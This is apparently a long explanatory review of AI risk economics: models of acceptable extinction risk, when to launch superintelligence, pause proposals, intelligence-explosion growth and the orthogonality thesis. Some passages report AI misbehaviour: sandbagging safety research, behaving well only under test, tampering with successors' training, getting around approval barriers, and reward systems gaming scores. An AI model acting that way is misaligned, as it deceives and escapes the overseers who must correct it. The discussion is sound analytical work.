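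Jones also asks how much danger a society should accept to get richer. He starts from the value of a year of life in the United States, which is about $250,000. That is roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year, about $40,000.

The answer depends on how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, while with a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

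A simplified example, not one of Jones's results, shows how much risk aversion affects the acceptable risk. In it, a year of life is now worth 6 units, and AI either kills everyone or raises consumption tenfold. With logarithmic utility, which is a risk aversion of 1, a year after the tenfold rise is worth 6 + ln 10 = 8.3 units. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by 8.3 equals 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With a risk aversion of 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today. That is still 6 units now but only 6.9 after the tenfold rise, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

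| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited consumption | Approaches 100% | 14% |
| Twice as many years of life, same consumption | 50% | 50% |
| Both ten times the consumption and twice as many years | 64% | 57% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units, so unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than a tenfold rise in wealth. Since no amount of consumption would be enough for them to set aside ordinary caution, anyone who says that AI's benefits are too large for such caution has to name benefits other than consumption.

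In Jones's model, society can stop using AI at any time. He assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, though he says he made up the risk figures. With logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived and carry a total extinction risk of about 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a risk aversion of 3, the total risk falls to 2%.

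His 4% is lower than the 13% in the simplified case because people who can stop will take the most valuable growth first and refuse the rest. In his model, a tenfold rise takes about 23 years and has a total risk of about 21%, which would be worth accepting for people with logarithmic utility but not for people with a risk aversion of 2.

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody in any of these cases should use the AI. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, 10% growth can justify a yearly risk of at most about 1.7%. Nobody can measure the risk of superintelligence anywhere near that precisely, so the model is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for choosing government policy.

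It also shows why people might reasonably accept different levels of risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. Poor people have more to gain from growth but very little say in how fast companies develop AI.

### Longer lives and later generations

Longer life changes the calculation because people don't tire of it as quickly as they tire of consumption. Both this benefit and the danger from AI can also be measured as changes in the chance of dying. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may care only about which choice gives them a better chance of living. Jones finds that even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept an existential risk of about 25% if AI would halve death rates.

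Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%.

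Bostrom compares this to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. But a patient chooses for herself, and if she dies, the rest of humanity goes on. He also says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the fraction of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. One reader pointed out that the model would then justify killing about 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, so life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

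Counting future generations shifts the answer towards caution, though not in every model. In Jones's simple model, the number of future people makes no difference, because they would all gain from growth and lose from extinction. Future people matter when the choice is whether to build superintelligence now or later, because those born in two hundred years could benefit either way, but only if humanity survives until then.

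Suppose that AI could end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then allow about 62 million deaths, based on Bostrom's daily figure. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If a hundred times as many future people also count, a cut of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on whether he counts future people. In 2003 he showed that very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely and future people mattered. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. When he posted it on a forum, he wrote that he had originally planned to include the view that counts future people, but had left it for future work that might never get done.

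### When to launch

Most of the 2026 paper is about delaying a launch. Bostrom supposes that safety research makes a launch less risky by some percentage every year, while people go on dying of other causes. On these assumptions, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research saves more lives than are lost by waiting.

According to Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, the figure Irving gives, depends on how quickly research reduces that risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years and launch when it reaches 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait about four years and launch at 3%. But if research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, they should launch immediately, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

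Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks what is best for humanity's survival and reaches a rule similar in form to Bostrom's. In his model, people should wait until the yearly improvement in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. That risk is presumably far smaller than an individual's yearly risk of death, so the same evidence about safety can support a short wait under Bostrom's rule and a very long one under Binder's.

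Bostrom's figures also overstate the harm of waiting. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% chance of death every year, starting now. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that lower rate, if research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, people should keep waiting until the risk is about 6% rather than 19%. The threshold would rise as today's population aged, but far fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than his model implies.

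He then divides development into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a system that could be AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress on safety, then about a year of progress nearly as fast, before the easy problems run out. In this version, the best pause often comes after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, and lasts a few months to a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," and in many cases he would even speed up the first phase to get such a system sooner.

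He also considers a version in which nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it as they make it safer. They can tell a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. People then do best by setting the date based on the test results, which works only if those in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

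Much of the advice assumes a burst of progress in the second phase, but a misaligned system might deliberately help badly with the research, or behave well only while people were testing it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads both this paper and an earlier one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice for the first phase but not for the second. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

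### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As the news agency ANI reported, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. This is the only part of the plan that a company can carry out alone, and it doesn't by itself slow development. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November.

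The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a more detailed proposal. In its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors count chips and check data centres to make sure neither side cheats. The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks such a treaty is possible, according to the summary of his July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

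The usual objection to slowing down is that a country that does so will lose to one that doesn't. Gan's model suggests that it will, but later than people might expect. He imagines a follower six months behind the leader that gets about 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it needs twelve months to catch up rather than six. The leader could use some of that time to make its systems safer.

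But a slowdown by one country can make the world less safe. In some of Gan's examples, rules that lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe raise the total chance, because they let a less careful rival catch up when both have very capable systems. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to work on safety, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He notes, though, that current leads last only a few months and that it isn't clear who is ahead.

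A joint pause avoids this problem if each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan argues that this gets harder every month, because even if both countries stop training stronger systems, they keep installing chips. A country that secretly restarted could therefore move faster in the second year than in the first. In his main example, the agreement can last about 19 months. If both sides also do safety research that the other can verify, it can last about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither side should sign. Plan A needs 60 months. Gan took several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses and assumed others, so the exact figures mean little, but he has identified a real difficulty for any long pause that lets the number of chips keep growing.

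Other critics doubt that the extra time would make anyone safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Officials might fill the time with paperwork. An exception for national security might move the work into secret military projects, and a temporary pause might become permanent. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. Better safety techniques don't always lower the risk either. Binder points out that selfish developers who want to survive should still accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. A technique that cut the danger from 60% to 40% might persuade such a developer to launch instead of waiting.

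The case for a pause is strongest if researchers can name the experiments they would run during it. If Bostrom is right, the most useful experiments need a system close to AGI, which means pausing late. By then the world would have many more chips, and a country that cheated on the pause might need only a few months to win the race to AGI.

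## How fast AI could improve itself, and what the speed changes

A few months' lead could win the race to superintelligence only if AI improves enormously in those months. That depends mostly on what happens once AI systems do the research that produces their successors. People have argued about this for sixty years and use "fast" and "slow" to mean quite different things.

### By the clock and by the economy

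In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) sets this classification alongside Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that self-improvement past a critical point reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less".

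In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

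The same takeoff can be fast by one definition and slow by the other. Suppose AI that is still worse than people at some kinds of research doubles world output between 2030 and 2034. In 2035 a company builds a system that matches people at every kind of research, and five days later it is superintelligent. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition, because the system went from human level to superintelligence in five days, but slow by Christiano's, because the four-year doubling came first. If instead a government kept AI inside laboratories for thirty years while it advanced from human level to superintelligence, then released it, and output doubled within a year, the takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

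"Recursive self-improvement", the usual term for AI improving AI, is also ambiguous. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that AI carries out with no human help. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

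### From Good's argument to a growth model

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes I. J. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines. But a better designer doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the next improvement may also be harder to make. If one generation adds 10 points to some score and each later generation adds half as much as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

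Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as *optimisation power*, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the work, the effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. Once AI does most of the work, every improvement to the AI adds to the effort, and growth speeds up if effort rises faster than recalcitrance.

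Economists have a version of this ratio that they can try to estimate. It adapts a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Call the level of AI software *S*, and suppose that when *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two more numbers describe research itself:

- λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
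- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as *S* rises.

Once AI does all the research, a higher *S* means more researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by *S*^λ. It also means more of the easy ideas have already been found, which divides the growth rate by *S*^β. The percentage growth rate of *S* is therefore *c*·*S*^(λ−β), where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as *S* grows.

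Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 78 months | 30 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last. The endless series of 12, 9.7, 7.9 and so on adds up to about 64 months, so the equation produces infinitely many doublings in a little over five years. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. AI still improves itself in that case, but few people would call the result an explosion.

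Every row has the same starting point, and the second doubling differs by only a few months. Someone watching the first two years could easily mistake one row for another, particularly with noisy data.

### Why growth would stop short of infinity

Real software can't keep up the pace in the top row indefinitely, because the thirtieth doubling would have to take less than a day and later ones less than a second. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. He argues that the equation breaks down because it treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps that each take time.

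Ord calls the time an AI takes to build a better AI the *generation time*. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of speeding up computers. If the first doubling in speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord shows that this result depends on the generation time shrinking towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last.

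Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling in the top row needed its own three-month training run, AI would fall behind the equation's schedule at the eighth doubling. By then *S* would have grown 128-fold, and it would keep doubling every three months, growing sixteenfold a year. Companies can shorten the loop by improving a model they have already trained. But Ord expects most of the very short loops to soon stop producing gains, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

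There are also limits on how high *S* can go. A chip can do only so much computation with a given amount of energy, today's kind of neural network may have a ceiling, and some skills may need data that nobody has collected. Ord finds it plausible that progress would first climb from human speed to machine speed, then continue exponentially for a while, and then level off. An explosion of this kind might stop well short of perfect reasoning and still be dangerous, just as a nuclear chain reaction ends almost at once but can destroy a city. The limits keep *S* finite, but they would make people safer only if they took effect before AI became dangerous.

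### Are good ideas getting too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is one of the most detailed cases against the intelligence explosion. One of his main arguments concerns diminishing returns. Economists have found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each gain in AI will lead to less further progress than the one before.

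The chip record shows that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that a loop would fizzle out. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If every doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up. The test in the growth model is whether λ/β is greater than 1, and chips pass it easily. (They may owe some of that to better equipment rather than to more people.)

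The evidence for AI software is thinner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. The co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper relies on estimates of λ/β by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. Across all three, the intervals run from about 0.4 to 3.2.

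Using the average estimates of λ (1.40) and β (1.01), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes four and a half months, roughly the time better software now takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI already does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

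A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord, like most economists, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The estimate is probably too high because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the rapid growth in computing power over the same years, a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio the same would make little difference, since the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. But if computing power explains enough of the past gains to bring the ratio below 1, progress wouldn't accelerate.

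Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in measures such as chess ratings. Ord answers this kind of argument by noting that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each fixed gain in rating points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed amount, so the same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. This weakens Thorstad's point, but it also weakens opposing claims that progress is exponential.

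### Chips, experiments and the physical world

A company that automated its research could have a workforce far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. They therefore estimate that the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error.

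But researchers need chips to run experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, a million extra researchers can't run more than that. They can choose better experiments, which helps, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a software-only explosion looks impossible, but it remains possible if small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to some extent, and AI might get better at it.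 Nobody outside AI companies has the data to settle this.

Software improvements may also depend on having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. If that continues and the supply of chips stops growing, new ideas will bring smaller and smaller gains. A company could buy more chips with the money its AI earns, but this is much slower than improving software because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

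Some parts of the research may also stay hard to automate. Suppose a model's computing cost is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even cutting that process's cost to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the gains in one part of the work and further improvement has to wait for progress in another.

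Outside computing, tests take time no matter how clever the tester is. Luuk simulated agents that searched for advances by testing ideas one at a time. An agent that always chose the best available idea finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and in about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long. He also proved that an agent nine times as good at choosing could never be more than nine times as fast.

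The simulation supports Pinker's point about experiments, but it assumes that intelligence helps only with choosing which idea to test. Good scientists also design quicker tests and learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that the delays limit purely digital work much less, and AI research is mostly digital. So his argument applies better to what a superintelligence could do in a laboratory than to how quickly one could be developed.

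This also means that AI progress could speed up in some fields long before others. Cunningham and colleagues call an improvement *narrow* if it helps with tasks a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster, and *broad* if it helps with most valuable work. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring major advances in mathematics and software while medicine and management change slowly. A narrow acceleration could become broad if a system that was good only at improving AI discovered how to make AI learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do.

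### What people can measure so far

In late 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made the sceptical case that no system had shown sustained self-improvement, that experiments had levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in how AI systems are built. El Louadi added that spending on research had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a well-known exam for AI had shrunk from 16 points to less than 4. This comparison proves little, because exam scores cannot exceed 100% and the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

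The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do each of a set of computer tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the recent trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will handle projects that take a person several months.

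METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and METR warns against using them to measure longer horizons. Ord's deeper objection is that a time horizon, like the time a machine runs before it fails, can go to infinity just because reliability reaches 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in the test perfectly but could still be bad at learning new skills or coming up with original ideas.

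AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies produced these figures themselves, and they have a commercial reason to report impressive ones. Even so, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not built an AI that designs its own successor without human help, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

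AI could do a large share of research without making it much faster. Suppose research is a series of tasks, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then takes 74% as long, so it is only 1.35 times as fast. At 80% it would be five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This is one reason a sceptic could be right about AI's effect on research for years and then turn out to be wrong within months. The gain in speed depends heavily on the last few tasks, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks in AI research that experienced people can complete.

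Direct estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. An influential 2025 study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

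AI may also be learning to choose which research to do, a skill often called taste. Anthropic compared its staff's choices about what to do next in a research project with Claude's. Claude's choices were better half the time with the 2025 models, and 64% of the time with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If this result holds outside Anthropic, the remaining human tasks may be easier to automate than sceptics expect.

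### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to calculate whether the loop of AI improving AI could already sustain itself. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. By their estimates, research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort should eventually double the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For AI to keep improving itself without outside help, those 4.5 points must double the research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

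Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's best generally available model gained 16 points. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points would increase the research effort by about half instead of doubling it, so the self-improvement loop would gradually weaken without new staff and chips. With METR's lower survey figures, each point raised productivity by only 2 to 4%.

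This is the best available evidence that an explosion had not started by mid-2026, but it gives little reassurance that one won't start in 2027. The 9% is an average, and the gains have probably been uneven. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and it falls to 11% if λ/β is 1.4, as in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. But the true figure could also be well below 9%, because a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research if the experiments still take as long.

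In its summary of the work, METR says the researchers "can't rule out a substantial acceleration". Chan and colleagues go further. They agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but they think it is getting close and that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years. Their paper matters partly because Pachocki and Clark, who signed it, work for companies that are trying to automate this research. But the signatures don't make up for the missing data, and the paper acknowledges that the evidence on chips is mixed and that the evidence on other bottlenecks is indirect or absent.

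The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts as new evidence has come in. In April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it expected AI to pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In February 2026, its forecasters judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In November, they published an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

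That update followed a METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi writes that the chance of AI being able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is substantial but below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal. The growth model is sensitive in the same way, so even careful forecasters can make reversals like these, and nobody should plan around a single year.

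### Errors, warnings and leads

Faster progress would leave people less time to notice mistakes and fix them. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a six-month government inquiry into one model would span as much progress as five years do now. Safety research would also speed up if AI did it, but public debate, legislation and the training of inspectors would speed up much less. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to recognise a problem. A misaligned AI could also pass its goals on to its successors by tampering with their training.

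Faster improvement also leaves fewer chances to notice warning signs. Collier hopes that lessons from one system will apply to the next, but that hope fails if a company goes from a good research assistant to a superintelligence between two releases, because nobody gets to study the systems in between.

A faster takeoff also makes a small lead worth more. A company six months ahead of its rival has AI about 1.4 times as capable if AI's ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's remark that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But rivals can copy or steal ideas, and if progress levels off at the same point for everyone, the follower eventually catches up. The lead would last only if the company or government with the lead used it in time, for instance to disable its rivals' computers. That possibility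 could tempt a rival to attack first.

A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. Extra time helps only if people use it, and competition may stop them from doing so. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without an intelligence explosion, and people may find it easier to ignore a danger that grows by a few per cent a year. A slow takeoff would also give more countries and groups time to obtain powerful AI, which would lower the risk of one group seizing power but raise the risk of misuse. Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff was likely to be slow, when many people who feared AI expected it to be sudden. According to Zvi, Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

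A fast takeoff might not end in disaster. In Luuk's account, a superintelligent AI could cause a rapid catastrophe only if it also had the necessary knowledge or acquired it quickly, used that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and then misused that control. In his simulations of digital work, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow approval from outside. Such barriers help only while the AI can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs this year. Whether an AI would misuse its control depends on its goals. If its makers had already solved alignment, a fast takeoff could bring cures decades sooner, although whoever controlled the AI would still hold enormous power.

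Speed changes the odds by changing how many mistakes people can survive, and how much that matters depends on how many they are likely to make. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can be fairly calm about a month-long takeoff, while Yudkowsky, who thinks it is extremely hard, isn't reassured by a ten-year one.

### What would change people's minds

Those who expect an explosion and those who doubt it disagree about quantities that companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, how much computing it takes to train their models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same chips, and with twice as many chips and the same researchers. If extra researchers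 were nearly useless without more chips, that would be strong evidence against a software-only explosion.

Doubters should also change their minds if efficiency kept growing faster while the supply of chips and staff stayed flat, or if each point on the index began to add well over 15% to research effort. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose two simpler triggers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND. They write that people who assume AGI is far away should think again if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it does more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, AI did 26% of the company's research in August.

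People who expect an intelligence explosion also need to say what evidence would count against their view. The most informative would be a company where AI did 80 or 90% of the research but AI software improved no faster than before. That would suggest that experiments or the remaining human tasks limit the speed of progress. A long plateau in AI performance on new and harder tests would also be evidence against an explosion, especially if companies kept spending more.

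Ord would like companies to report their generation times as well, because shortening them drives the most extreme growth. OpenAI has started publishing better data by releasing a record of how its models' initial training has improved over time. Zvi says OpenAI proposed this as a measure for pacing development.

Even with good data, we may not be able to tell in advance whether progress will keep accelerating. Ord shows that a stretch of accelerating growth looks much the same whether it is about to level off or continue. And if progress sped up tenfold within a year and a half, an annual report would arrive too late to be much use. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to decide beforehand how they would respond to each warning sign, while they still have time to debate it.

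## Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

The danger of a fast takeoff depends largely on the superintelligence's goals. Some people hope that it would work out what is right and do it, whatever goal its makers had given it. In that case, humanity could survive even if nobody had solved alignment.

### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known argument against this hope. Bostrom asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had the same layout and kinds of cell, so they are close neighbours in that space. Because people only know minds from this small cluster, they tend to expect human feelings in anything clever. An AI didn't evolve in a social species, so it needn't care about friends,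 food or its reputation.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. The same skill can find the quickest route to a hospital or away from a bank robbery. He accepts a few limits on which goals a system can have. For example, a very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

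The idea that beliefs alone never make anyone act goes back to David Hume. If you know that a glass contains poison, you will refuse to drink it only if you also want to live. On this view, an AI could learn every moral truth and still not act on any of them.

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate people on their own. An AI might have another desire that always outweighed those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. He adds that someone might build a system with nothing like human beliefs or desires. This last suggestion is less convincing, because it's hard to see how a system could plan without something that works like a desire.

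Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate being intelligent from being reasonable. Parfit imagines a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning. A superintelligence with equally strange preferences could be just as powerful as a reasonable one.

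### Possible minds and likely minds

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible. The strong form is that a superintelligence with one goal is about as easy to build as one with any other. Bostrom's thesis is the weak form, and he says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence whatever goal you choose would be easy. He thinks it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

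The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the weak claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This complaint is fair, because an outcome can be possible but very unlikely, like a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. To show that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals, pessimists need evidence about how people will build it.

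*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) points to reinforcement learning systems, in which skill and goal are separate. Engineers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to score higher. They can do this for almost any target they know how to score, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned points.

But Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be different. A system can learn to play a video game from a crude score, but nobody knows whether it could learn to do science or run a company that way. If a system can only gain those abilities through training that involves human purposes, then high intelligence is compatible with fewer goals than the strong claim implies.

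### Whether reason leads to morality

Deutsch believes that moral knowledge is objective. Hume's followers object that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Deutsch answers in *The Beginning of Infinity* that nobody can derive a scientific theory from observations either, but people can use facts to criticise both scientific theories and moral ideas. For example, some Americans in the nineteenth century claimed that Providence intended black people to be slaves. A bestselling book by a slave wouldn't have logically refuted the claim, but it could have ruined the explanation that made many people believe it.

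Criticism works well against moral views that depend on factual mistakes, as the defence of slavery did. It can also show someone that two of their goals conflict. But an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no conflicting goals, and it may have no false beliefs either, so it isn't clear what criticism would change.

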